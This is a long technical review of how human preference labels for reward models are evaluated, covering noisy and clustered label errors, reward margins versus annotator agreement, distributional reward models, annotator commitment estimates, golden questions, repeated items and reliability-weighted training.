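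The most direct comparison of random and clustered errors is in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained simulated robots on preference labels for pairs of movements. They flipped labels either at random or on the pairs with the closest reward model scores, and used RIME, a method that filters out labels that conflict strongly with the reward model. With 30% of labels flipped, a running robot's average final score was 473 after random flips and 182 after flips on close pairs. With 40% flipped, the scores were 309 and 2.

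The pattern didn't hold for a walking robot with 30% of labels flipped, which scored higher after flips on close comparisons (498) than after random flips (363), although results varied a lot between runs. The study also measured only how well the robots performed, so it doesn't directly show how many errors RIME found.

Errors on close comparisons can be hard to find, but they do less harm, because choosing the slightly worse of two similar options misleads a model only slightly. Li and colleagues found this when they replaced the simulated annotator with an AI model that judged images of a cart balancing a pole. The AI model chose wrongly 45.8% of the time, mostly between similar images, but a model trained on its choices still learned to balance the pole fairly well. Training with the same share of random errors failed completely.

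## Reward margins compared with how strongly people prefer and how often they agree

A reward model's margin can be close to zero because people find the two responses about equally good, or because they have strong but opposite preferences. To tell these cases apart, researchers need datasets in which annotators state how strongly they prefer a response, or in which several people label the same comparison.

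### Stated strength

In an early check in 2023, Meta measured how often the reward models for its Llama 2 chat assistants, one for helpfulness and one for safety, ranked two responses the same way as its annotators. The annotators had picked the better response and marked how much better it was.

| How much better the chosen response was | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
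| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Reward model accuracy fell almost to chance for the weakest preferences. But Meta's annotators also agreed with one another less often when the responses were similar, so these figures can't show whether accuracy fell because the responses were similar or because annotators disagreed about them. Meta had also added a term to the training loss that encouraged a larger gap in scores where annotators had stated a stronger preference, so part of any link between preference strength and scores was deliberate.

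In a second check, three annotators rated individual responses on a seven-point scale, and Meta found that its reward scores matched the ratings well overall. This was not guaranteed, since training only constrains the difference in scores between responses to the same prompt. The comparison is of little use for measuring disagreement, because ratings of 4, 4 and 4 have the same average as ratings of 1, 4 and 7.

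Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, tested the size of the margin more directly. They used OpenAI's dataset of Reddit summaries, in which annotators rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 9. For each pair of summaries, they computed the absolute difference between the scores from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, ignoring which summary the annotator had chosen. This difference rose clearly with the annotators' confidence. A smaller reward model and a language model used to pick the better summary were both less accurate on the low-confidence comparisons.

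The team concluded that score distance could serve as a proxy for human judgments of difficulty. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because a trend across nine confidence levels can look clear even if confidence explains little of the variation between individual comparisons. An annotator can also be completely confident about a choice that others would make differently.

### Whether people share their firm preferences

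If people nearly always shared one another's firm preferences, it would hardly matter whether margins tracked strength or agreement. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) seems to support that premise. It holds out one HelpSteer3 annotator's label at a time, in cases where the remaining annotators all preferred the same response. The held-out annotator agreed with them 96.35% of the time when their average strength was 1.5 or less on a scale from 1 to 3, and in all 3,929 cases when it was higher.

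The perfect agreement is probably an artifact of filtering. If HelpSteer3 used the same filter as HelpSteer2-Preference, which left no labels more than two points apart, then when two annotators' labels average more than 1.5, the third annotator can't prefer the other response. For instance, if two labels are both 2, the third has to be at least 1. Only two labels of 1 allow a third label of −1.

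The results differ for unfiltered labels. In a study of the causes of annotator disagreement, Zhang and colleagues found that some annotators significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked to judge. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators were fully consistent about harmlessness in 87% of MultiPref comparisons, but preferred opposite responses on helpfulness in 43%.

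Averaging can make such disagreements look like near ties. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that the average preference strength rounded to zero in 22% of comparisons. Their annotators could not choose a tie, so an average near zero means they disagreed about which response was better, as with labels of −1, −1 and 1.

How much people disagree also depends on the question format. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared direct choices with separate ratings and found that the amount of disagreement on a comparison in one format correlated at only 0.2 with the amount in the other. Some of this mismatch is due to chance, because each comparison had only two annotators. But a reward model gives the same scores in both formats, which limits how well its margins could track disagreement in both.

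### Response time, stated strength and agreement as training signals

*ResponseRank* tests which human signal is best for training a reward model to learn how strong a preference is. The method ranks the comparisons in a group by that signal, then trains the model to give every comparison a positive margin, with larger margins for those ranked higher. If the signal is annotator agreement, a comparison with a 4–0 vote should get a larger margin than one with a 3–1 vote. When a group has only one comparison, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

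The researchers tried three signals on MultiPref, whose 227 crowd workers marked each preference as clear or slight. They trained 30 models with each signal, on different splits of the data, and tested them on RewardBench 2.

Using agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training and matched the ordinary model's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons. Stated strength added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Response time, included on the theory that people decide faster when their preference is stronger, did not help. Ranking comparisons at random, as a control, improved accuracy on held-out MultiPref labels but not on RewardBench 2, so the ranking loss itself accounts for some of the gain on MultiPref.

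The comparison favors agreement because agreement is measured from four people's labels, while the ordinary model learned from one. The response-time result may not apply to other datasets. MultiPref's annotators also had to judge several aspects of the responses and justify their choices, so the recorded time includes much more than the time spent choosing. In simulations where response time did depend on preference strength, the method needed only 61–83% of the data to match ordinary training.

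Stated strength was also at a disadvantage, because the method can only rank comparisons with different strengths, and MultiPref has just two levels, which annotators used unequally. In HelpSteer2-Preference, multiplying each comparison's loss by its stated strength (1, 2 or 3) raised the score on the original RewardBench from 91.5 to 92.7, although Meta's method of requiring a larger gap for stronger preferences gave no improvement. These strengths were averages over three annotators, so they partly measure agreement. In both studies, then, the signal that clearly helped combined several people's labels.

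An improvement in training doesn't show how closely an ordinary reward model's margins already match the strength of human preferences. *ResponseRank* proposes a direct measure, the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the differences in quality. Researchers can compute it in simulations, but real preference data doesn't include the true sizes.

### Margins on split comparisons

Zhang and colleagues tested whether small margins identify split comparisons, where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. They used 500 held-out comparisons from each dataset and reported the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen split comparison is scored as more divisive than a randomly chosen comparison that isn't split. Guessing gives 0.5. For ordinary reward models, they treated a smaller margin as a sign of a split. The last two rows of the table show models that predict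 a range of scores for each response.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 65.1% | 0.494 | – |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 63.8% | 0.400 | – |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 0.582 |
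| Distribution over ratings | – | – | 0.648 |

No ordinary model did better than guessing. If 11% of the 500 MultiPref comparisons were split, the sampling error would be about ±0.08, so only Nemotron's 0.400 is clearly different from 0.5. Nemotron tended to give split comparisons larger margins.

Training on every annotator's label made the model less confident. On comparisons where nobody opposed the majority's choice, the average probability of the response with the higher score fell from 0.79 to 0.67. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, likewise found smaller margins after training on vote shares than after training on majority labels. The reduction evidently wasn't concentrated on split comparisons, where the training should in theory have helped because a 2–2 vote pulls the margin toward zero. A possible reason is that annotators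 often split over length and format, and a model may have learned a firm average preference about these that it applies to every pair.

Margins seem to be smaller when annotators consider the two responses close. The Skywork model's average probability was 0.84 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.76 when most of them called a tie. For the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels, the averages were 0.79 and 0.66. Zhang and colleagues also had a language model judge the same kinds of MultiPref comparisons. It picked a winner in 73% of comparisons with an agreed winner, 43% of agreed ties and 74% of comparisons with diverging preferences.

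The margin is therefore best understood as a rough estimate of how strongly people prefer one response on average. Even when people agreed that two responses were tied, the Skywork model predicted that about three in four people would choose the same one. A small margin is some evidence that a choice is close. A large margin makes a given label more likely to match the scores, but a sizable group may still firmly prefer the other response.

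*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides a partial replication with far more labels per comparison. It collected 25 labels for each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. For six highly ranked reward models, score differences correlated less with human preferences when people found the responses similar, and also when people disagreed. Some drop was inevitable, because correlations shrink when a subset contains only small differences in human preference.

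The study's measure of disagreement also mixes the two cases. It is one minus the share of votes for the more popular response, with each tie counted as half a vote. A 13–12 split scores 0.48, while 25 votes for a tie score 0.50. The comparisons with the highest disagreement scores can therefore include some where everyone agreed that the responses were equally good.

### Models that predict a range of scores

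A model can represent how close two responses are separately from how much annotators disagree about them if it predicts a range of scores for each response. The model by Zhang and colleagues outputs an average score and a variance. A score difference below 0.5 corresponds to a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 to a slight preference, and anything larger to a significant preference. Training adjusts both outputs until the predicted shares of these answers match the annotators' shares.

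Suppose two responses have the same average score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of people will call it a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts 13% ties and 62% significant preferences, half in each direction. An ordinary reward model would give a margin of zero in both cases.

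This model picked the preferred response as accurately as the ordinary ones did, and its AUROC was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. A model that predicts how many annotators will give each rating from 1 to 5 reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. AUROCs this low mean the models are unreliable on individual examples, but they can help researchers choose which examples to inspect. Zhang and colleagues used the rating model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Among the 50 it ranked most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and 8 had an unclear request.

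Fang and colleagues explain why ordinary preference labels don't pin down such a model. If response A has average score $r_A$ and standard deviation $s_A$, and likewise for B, the probability that someone prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An average difference of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 1 gives 84%, and so does a difference of 3 with a standard deviation of 3. Multiplying all averages and standard deviations by the same number never changes a prediction. In their experiments, a model trained only on preferences produced averages and spreads that were strongly correlated, so its spread wasn't a separate measure of disagreement.

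Their solution is to ask people whether each response exceeds two fixed quality thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people think a response exceeds the lower threshold and 50% think it exceeds the higher one, its average quality score is 1, with a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 69% and 50%, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

Existing datasets rarely contain such judgments, so the team got them from another reward model or from DeepSeek's language models. With training on MultiPref, this raised RewardBench accuracy from the ordinary model's 71.7% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. The extra information from the AI judges may explain much of that gain, and a spread learned from their judgments doesn't necessarily match how much people disagree.

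Wang, He and colleagues dropped the assumption that scores follow a bell curve and developed a diffusion model that turns random noise into a score step by step. Repeating this process, 32 times by default, gives a set of scores that can have several peaks. The team compared these scores with repeated human ratings of helpfulness in HelpSteer2. The model's scores had more than one peak for 37.6% of responses whose human ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by more, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings.

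Raters disagree more often on responses for which the model predicts several peaks, but the trend is weak. About 43% of the responses had ratings at least two points apart, and by these figures the share rises to about 53% when the model predicts several peaks. For helpfulness, the model's predictions were closer to the human ratings than a single distribution used for every response, but for correctness the single distribution did better on two of the three measures.

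### Differences between subjects

The weight to give a conflict between score and label also depends on how well the reward model predicts people's choices on that subject. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two reward models on comparisons from LM Arena, a website where users choose between answers from different AI models. One was a public model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The other was LM Arena's own model, which has 32 billion parameters and was trained on more than five million human preferences. The test included only comparisons with a clear human winner.

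The last two columns of the table estimate what a contradiction is worth. They assume that 10% of the human labels are wrong and that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'. If the model picks the truly better response with probability a, it matches a label with probability 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a). For the public model on coding, that probability is 0.573, so a is 0.59. The chance that a contradicted label is wrong is then

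$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.59}{1 - 0.573} \approx 14\%$$

| Subject | Comparisons | Public model matches | LM Arena's model matches | Contradicted label is wrong, public model | Contradicted label is wrong, LM Arena's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57.3% | 73.9% | 14% | 31% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 70.8% | 87.5% | 26% | 78% |
| Other expert topics | 200 | 65.5% | 71.5% | 20% | 27% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 59.6% | 74.2% | 15% | 31% |

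When the public model contradicts a coding label, the chance that the label is wrong therefore rises only from 10% to 14%. In mathematics, a label that LM Arena's model contradicts would be more likely wrong than right. These figures are averages, and a contradiction with a large margin should be stronger evidence of a mistake. The samples are also fairly small, so the public model's accuracy on coding could be anywhere from about 50% to 64%, although the difference between its accuracy on coding and on mathematics is probably real.

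Unreliable human labels can't fully explain the public model's poor result on coding, because LM Arena's model matched 73.9% of the same labels. LM Arena's model may have done better partly because it learned the preferences of the site's own users. Good benchmark results don't guarantee a match with those preferences. The public model did poorly on coding even though it had the highest average on five benchmarks among the reward models and AI judges that Wang and colleagues compared with their diffusion model.

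Averaging over many comparisons doesn't necessarily remove such errors. Li and colleagues also used each reward model's scores to rank 18 AI models on 500 everyday requests, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.25.

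## Using reward models to test individual annotators

A single label that conflicts with a reward model's scores is weak evidence about the annotator. But an annotator may produce a thousand labels a week, and a high rate of conflict across many of them could mean that they aren't reading the responses. In *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025, revised 2026), Liu and colleagues calculate how many labels are needed to make that judgment. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, by largely the same team, uses reward models to pick test questions. Both papers are about annotators who save effort, so their methods have to separate careless labels from honest disagreement.

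### Guesses and careful choices

The model in both papers is simple. An annotator reads a comparison carefully with probability h, the commitment rate, and otherwise picks a response at random. A careful annotator chooses response A with probability p, the share of all people who would prefer it. The probability of a label for A is therefore

$$hp + \frac{1-h}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + h\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

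If 95% of people prefer A, an annotator with h = 0.8 chooses it 86% of the time.

Suppose that a share q of people prefer one response and the annotator chose the other. A guess leads to such a label with probability (1 − h)/2, and a careful reading leads to it with probability h(1 − q). The chance that the label was a guess is

$$P(\text{guess} \mid \text{contradiction}) = \frac{(1-h)/2}{(1-h)/2 + h(1-q)}$$

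The table gives the results for h = 0.8, along with the chance that a label for the more popular response was a guess.

| People who prefer the more popular response | Label against it was a guess | Label for it was a guess |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 70% | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| 99% | 0.93 | 0.11 |

This annotator guesses on 20% of comparisons overall. If the annotator contradicts the reward model on a 55–45 comparison, the probability that they guessed rises only to 22%. On a 95–5 comparison, it rises to 71%. Some guesses match what the annotator would have chosen after reading, so we count a label as wrong only if it differs from that choice. The probability that the label is wrong is 0.71 × 0.95 = 0.68 for the 95–5 comparison and 0.22 × 0.55 = 0.12 for the 55–45 one.

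In the golden-question paper, Liu and colleagues also describe a variant in which effort scales the difference in reward. It is the Bradley-Terry model with a multiplier β for each annotator, except that the multiplier is h and can't exceed 1. The two versions give nearly the same predictions for close comparisons, but their predictions differ for very clear ones. If 99.9% of people prefer A, an annotator with h = 0.8 picks B 10% of the time under the guessing model and 0.4% of the time under the scaling model. The scaling model probably fits someone who skims the responses better, since a quick look is enough to spot a terrible answer.

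Neither version describes an annotator who tries hard but still misjudges the responses, for instance because they don't know the subject. A 2024 workshop paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. The paper reports that the resulting preference models give more weight to factual accuracy. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues object more generally to describing an annotator with the same number in every context. A programmer, for example, may be careful and accurate on code but guess on questions about tax law.

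### Estimating the commitment rate

To estimate h, a company can compare the annotator's labels with those of a reference, such as an expert. If a careful annotator chooses A with probability p and the reference chooses it with probability $p_e$, the two agree with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + 2h\left(p-\frac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Averaged over many comparisons, the agreement rate is

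$$a = \frac{1 + ch}{2}$$

where c is the average of $4(p-\frac12)(p_e-\frac12)$. Here c measures how clear the comparisons are to both sides, and isn't the certainty score that had the same letter earlier. It is 1 if everyone always picks the same response and 0 if people split evenly.

Suppose the reference is a reward model that always picks the more popular response. Then c is 0.4 for comparisons where people split 70–30 and 0.9 where they split 95–5. If the reference is instead a human expert whose tastes vary like everyone else's, c is only 0.16 and 0.81, because the expert sometimes sides with the minority too.

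Solving for h gives the estimate (2a − 1)/c. With n comparisons, its standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1 - c^2h^2}}{c\sqrt{n}}$$

For h = 0.8 and 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.24 at c = 0.4 and 0.08 at c = 0.9. At c = 0.4, an annotator who guesses a fifth of the time agrees with the reference on 66% of comparisons, and one who never guesses agrees on 70%. One hundred comparisons are too few to detect that difference reliably. A company would need about 2,200 comparisons to reduce the standard error to 0.05 at c = 0.4, but only about 240 at c = 0.9.

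More data doesn't help if c is wrong, because the agreement rate depends only on the product of c and h. An agreement rate of 66% means h = 0.8 if c is 0.4, but h = 1 if c is 0.32. An overconfident reward model overstates c, so the test underestimates how careful annotators are.

Calibration can cause the opposite error, because a calibrated model predicts the labels that annotators record, including their guesses. If annotators guess on a fifth of comparisons, the model predicts 0.86 for a 95–5 comparison. The apparent c falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and an annotator with h = 0.8 gets an estimate of 1. The company has then measured how committed someone is relative to the average annotator. This can identify the worst annotators, but it won't reveal that the whole workforce is guessing a fifth of the time.

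### How many labels an expert has to check

Liu and colleagues treat monitoring as a test between two possibilities: the annotator's commitment rate is at most some low value, or it is at least some high value. They prove that for any test on n labels, the probabilities of the two possible errors add up to at least

$$\frac{1}{2}e^{-nD}$$

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how different the labels of the two kinds of annotator look. The bound holds even for an expert who knows exactly how people split on every comparison. Take rates of 0.8 and 1. If every comparison splits people 70–30, D is about 0.0037, and getting the sum of the errors down to 0.1 takes at least 430 or so labels. If every comparison splits people 95–5, the minimum is 28.

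To apply the bound to real data, the researchers needed a preference probability for each comparison. They used the calibrated predictions of public reward models for only two of the four datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Skywork preference dataset. For HelpSteer they used the average of human ratings on five attributes, and for UltraFeedback they used GPT-4's scores.

On three datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), the bound fell to a level the team considers reasonable with between 100 and 500 labels per annotator. The Skywork dataset required far fewer because most of its comparisons looked clear-cut, though that may be partly because the reward model was trained on the same labels. These figures are minimums, and a real expert would need more labels because they don't know the true probabilities.

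If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to check a few hundred of them, which Liu and colleagues consider infeasible. They point out that a company able to afford that much expert time could have the experts do the labeling, and would then need a way to assess the experts.

A reward model could check all 1,000 labels almost for free, which would cut the standard error at c = 0.4 to about 0.07. The team used reward models only to work out how hard the expert's job is, and didn't propose replacing the expert with one. If a company did replace the expert, sample size would no longer be the main problem. More labels wouldn't reduce the remaining errors, which would come from a wrong value of c and the reward model's own biases.

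### Asking the same question twice

Liu and colleagues instead recommend slipping some comparisons into an annotator's work twice and counting how often the two labels match. In their model, a guess matches the other label half the time, and a careful answer matches with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for careful people who change their minds. The rate of matching labels is

$$\frac{1 + (1-\delta)h}{2}$$

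This has the same form as agreement with an expert, with 1 − δ in place of c, so repeating comparisons gives more precise estimates whenever 1 − δ is greater than c. Its main advantage is that differences between people don't affect the result. An annotator who firmly prefers short answers will choose the short answer both times, even if others disagree. With δ = 0.02, the value in the team's main payment simulations, 100 repeated comparisons give a standard error of about 0.06 for h = 0.8. In their simulated tests, repetition outperformed the best possible expert check over a wide range of sample sizes. The advantage was greatest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where most comparisons were close.

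The case depends heavily on δ being small. In the small three-day study from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their choice 68% of the time. If all of them were careful, δ was 0.64 and 1 − δ was 0.36, so an expert check at c = 0.4 would be slightly more precise. Larger studies of repeated questions give a better idea of a realistic value for δ.

δ probably also depends on how close a comparison is. If a comparison splits people 70–30 because they have firm but different tastes, each person will give the same answer again, but if it splits them because everyone is unsure and picks the more popular response with 70% probability each time, the same person repeats a choice only 58% of the time. Repetition therefore works best where disagreement comes from taste, and loses much of its advantage where the responses are hard to tell apart.

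The formula also assumes that an annotator reads a given comparison either carefully both times or carelessly both times. If the annotator instead decides afresh each time, both readings are careful with probability h². With h = 0.8 and δ = 0, the labels then match 82% of the time instead of 90%, and the formula gives an estimate of 0.64. A company could correct for this by taking the square root of the estimate, if it knew that its annotators behaved this way.

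Lazy annotators can pass repeat tests if they follow a simple rule instead of choosing at random. Someone who always picks the longer response will pass every repeat test. Someone who always picks the response on the left will also pass unless the company swaps the order, but comparing their choices with a reward model's would quickly expose this habit.

Liu and colleagues also study how to pay annotators on the basis of such checks. They measure how far the company's payoff falls short of what it would get if it could observe h directly. This shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ with a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, and in proportion to 1/n with pay that rises steadily with the share of checks passed. Going from 100 checks to 400 would thus cut the shortfall by a factor of about 2.3 with the bonus and 4 with the steadily rising pay. The bonus does worse because, as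 the test becomes more precise, annotators can safely lower their effort to just above the pass mark.

### Choosing golden questions by certainty

A golden question is a comparison with a clear answer that a company mixes into ordinary work. Since c is close to 1 for such questions, each one gives as much information about an annotator as many ordinary comparisons. Writing good ones by hand is slow, so Liu and colleagues score all the comparisons with a reward model and select those with the highest certainty, where the predicted probability is furthest from one half. They suggest that human experts then remove unsuitable ones.

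The test questions should also look like the rest of the work, because an annotator who recognizes them can be careful only on those. The team recommends using a few dozen to a hundred, since annotators can more easily learn to recognize a small set.

The evidence that high-certainty comparisons have clear answers comes from a test on six datasets. On most of them, Skywork's reward model matched over 90% of the labels in the most certain tenth of comparisons. Two other reward models showed similar trends. However, not all the labels were ordinary human preferences. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the team kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response and counted the safe one as preferred, which is easier to predict than an ordinary preference.

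An accuracy just above 90% would also be too low for a test that allows no misses. If 5% of careful people give the "wrong" answer to each question, a careful annotator has a 64% chance of missing at least one question out of 20. A company should therefore either allow some misses or use only questions from the very top of the certainty ranking, which a large dataset makes possible.

If effort scales the reward difference, golden questions with near-universal agreement are poor at detecting careless annotators. Suppose an annotator with h = 0.5 answers a golden question on which 99.99% of people would agree. Under the guessing model, the annotator gets it right 75% of the time, so a handful of such questions will reveal the problem. Under the scaling model, the annotator gets it right 99% of the time and will rarely fail the test. Moderately clear questions would catch this annotator more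 often, but careful annotators would also get more of them wrong.

### The Prolific experiment

The team tried golden questions on 90 annotators from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each annotator saw nine comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF and picked the safer response in each. Two of the nine were golden questions, and annotators knew they would earn a bonus of half their base pay only if they passed this check.

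Two groups of 45 annotators saw the same two golden questions, which were the comparisons with the highest certainty. One group saw them unmarked, while the other saw them with an added sentence identifying them as attention checks and giving the response to select, as is common in surveys. The researchers then measured accuracy on the other seven comparisons.

| Type of golden question | Accuracy of annotators who passed both | Accuracy of annotators who failed at least one | Gap |
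|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison with a clear answer | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Comparison with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that real golden questions are better than instructions at telling good annotators from bad ones, but their experiment is too small to show this. Each arm has only 315 answers (45 people with seven questions each), and the difference between the two gaps is only 4.1 points. Even if half of the annotators had failed, which would be close to ideal for precision, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 points for each gap and 10 or 11 points for the difference. If nine of the 45 had failed, the margin for the 11.1-point gap alone would be about 10 points. It is still fairly likely that annotators who miss real golden questions also do worse elsewhere.

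Careful annotators may fail this check because the team assigned the instructed answer at random, so it sometimes contradicted the task. In one comparison, a user asks how to make an ex feel bad on social media, and the instruction is to select the response that explains how. An annotator who carefully picked the safer response would fail. Real golden questions avoid this false alarm.

The gap also can't show that golden questions made annotators more careful, although the paper suggests that they influence behavior. People who miss one obvious question would probably miss others whether or not they were tested. Measuring the effect on effort would require comparing all the annotators in one arm with all those in the other, or with annotators who had no golden questions.

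The seven remaining comparisons were also fairly easy, because the researchers used only comparisons where a reward model gave the recorded label a probability above 0.9. If careful people would give that label 95% of the time, the accuracies of 92.2% and 81.1% correspond to commitment rates of about 0.94 and 0.69. So even the annotators who failed probably read most of the comparisons. It is unknown whether they also put effort into close comparisons, which make up most of this dataset. Not every mismatch came from carelessness. In one of the seven comparisons, both responses explain how to shame a political opponent in a debate, and it isn't obvious which is safer.

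### Inferring reliability from overlapping labels

When several annotators label the same comparisons, a company can estimate their reliability without reward scores. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this as part of a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). The paper adapts Dawid and Skene's 1979 approach to combining the judgments of observers who make errors.

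RGPO assumes that each comparison has a hidden true preference: A is better, B is better, or they are tied. For each annotator, it estimates a table of probabilities, such as how often the annotator says "tie" when A is truly better. It alternates between two steps:

1. Given the current tables, compute how likely each of the three answers is for every comparison.
2. Given those probabilities, recompute every annotator's table and the overall frequency of each answer.

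The method gives more weight to annotators who usually choose the answer estimated to be better, then uses the new weights to update those estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time choose A and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. Assume there are no ties and that A and B are equally likely to be better before seeing the labels. The probability of these choices is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 if A is better and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144 if B is better. The method therefore gives B a 0.8 probability of being better, even though the majority chose A.

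An annotator's reliability score is their average probability of giving the correct answer across the three cases. Among MultiPref's 227 annotators, the mean was 0.646 and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Some scored below 0.4, but Huang and colleagues found that most of these had labeled too few comparisons for a stable estimate, so it would be a mistake to dismiss someone based on such a score.

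The score also depends on how often annotators use the tie option. An annotator who always picks a winner is wrong on every true tie, so their score can't exceed 0.67 even if they identify every better response. RGPO inferred ties in 29% of MultiPref comparisons, compared with 12% under a simple vote. Part of the spread in scores may therefore reflect how willing annotators are to pick a winner.

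HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers used each label's position in the record as a stand-in. Scores for the six positions ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. The researchers take this as evidence of real differences in how people label, but one position may combine labels from many people, so its score can't be used to assess an individual annotator.

RGPO drops the inferred ties and gives more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. Adding it to DPO training on MultiPref raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard from 43.7% to 46.6%. Without the reliability estimates, the win rate was 42.5%, so they seem to have helped. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, the full method scored 77.1%, slightly lower than the 78.2% for ordinary DPO. These tests are indirect, because a model could improve even if the annotators with low scores weren't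 careless.

The methods a company can use depend mostly on how it collects labels. RGPO needs several labels per comparison, which most preference datasets lack, and enough labels from each annotator. It can run on a finished dataset if the dataset records who gave each label. Comparing labels with reward scores also works on a finished dataset, and needs only one label per comparison. Golden questions and repeats have to be included from the start of labeling, but they can reveal a problem with a new annotator within days, before the company has paid for thousands of labels.

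### Careful annotators with minority tastes

A reward model can easily mistake an unusual taste for carelessness. Suppose that everyone agrees on 70% of comparisons, and that on the other 30%, four in five people prefer a detailed answer and one in five prefers a concise one. A perfectly calibrated reward model always picks the more popular response, and c is

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.88$$

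A careful annotator who likes concise answers agrees with the model only on the 70% of comparisons where everyone agrees. The estimated commitment rate is (2 × 0.7 − 1)/0.88 = 0.45, the same as for a typical annotator who guesses more than half the time. More labels would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong. The error comes from the assumption that a careful annotator chooses like a new random member of the population on each comparison, not from the reward model. The same person's taste affects all of their choices.

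RGPO has the same weakness, because it measures annotators against an answer inferred mostly from the majority. Huang and colleagues say the hidden true preference is a statistical device, not meant to impose one correct answer. Even so, an annotator whose tastes differ from the majority's gets a low score, and their vote counts for less in the next round of estimates.

If pay depends on agreement with a reward model, annotators with minority tastes also have a reason to hide them. Their surest way to earn more is to choose the response they expect the model to favor. The company would then be paying for labels it could have generated with the model, and the data would wrongly suggest that no annotators have minority tastes.

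Repeating questions is a good way to separate the two cases. The annotator who likes concise answers gives the same label both times, while someone with h = 0.45 matches their own earlier label only about 73% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues propose scoring annotators on several kinds of consistency and dividing the variation in labels into a part due to inconsistency and a part due to consistent differences between annotators. Under their scheme, only inconsistent annotators would count for less in training.

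Golden questions are fair to minorities if everyone agrees on the answer. A reward model's confidence doesn't guarantee that agreement, since ordinary reward models did no better than chance at identifying the comparisons that MultiPref and HelpSteer2 annotators firmly disagreed on. A company could reduce the risk of unfairness by first giving candidate questions to a varied group of careful people and dropping any they disagree on.

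An annotator with high consistency and low agreement might still be following a lazy rule, such as always picking the shorter response. Someone who sincerely prefers concise answers could produce similar labels. To tell the two apart, a company could include comparisons where the shorter response is plainly wrong, or ask the annotator to explain a few choices.

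## Annotators who give inconsistent answers when questions are repeated or reworded

Asking the same question twice is one of several ways to check whether annotators agree with themselves, none of which requires a reward model. In their position paper *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (also titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) take this idea from survey research. They argue that developers should check whether a label reflects any preference at all before deciding how to combine it with other people's labels.

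### From no opinion to a stable preference

Ghafouri and colleagues place answers on a range, with what the political scientist Philip Converse called non-attitudes in 1964 at one end. Converse found that on many policy questions, people's answers barely predicted what they would answer months later. They had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

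Preferences that people make up on the spot fall in the middle of the range. On this account, people hold a mix of considerations and answer from whichever comes to mind first. Someone rating a neutral reply about a controversial celebrity might see it as balanced one day and evasive another. Stable preferences are at the other end. They stay the same when questions are repeated or reworded, and they fit the person's other views. Some answers fall outside the range because the annotator misread the response or misunderstood the task.

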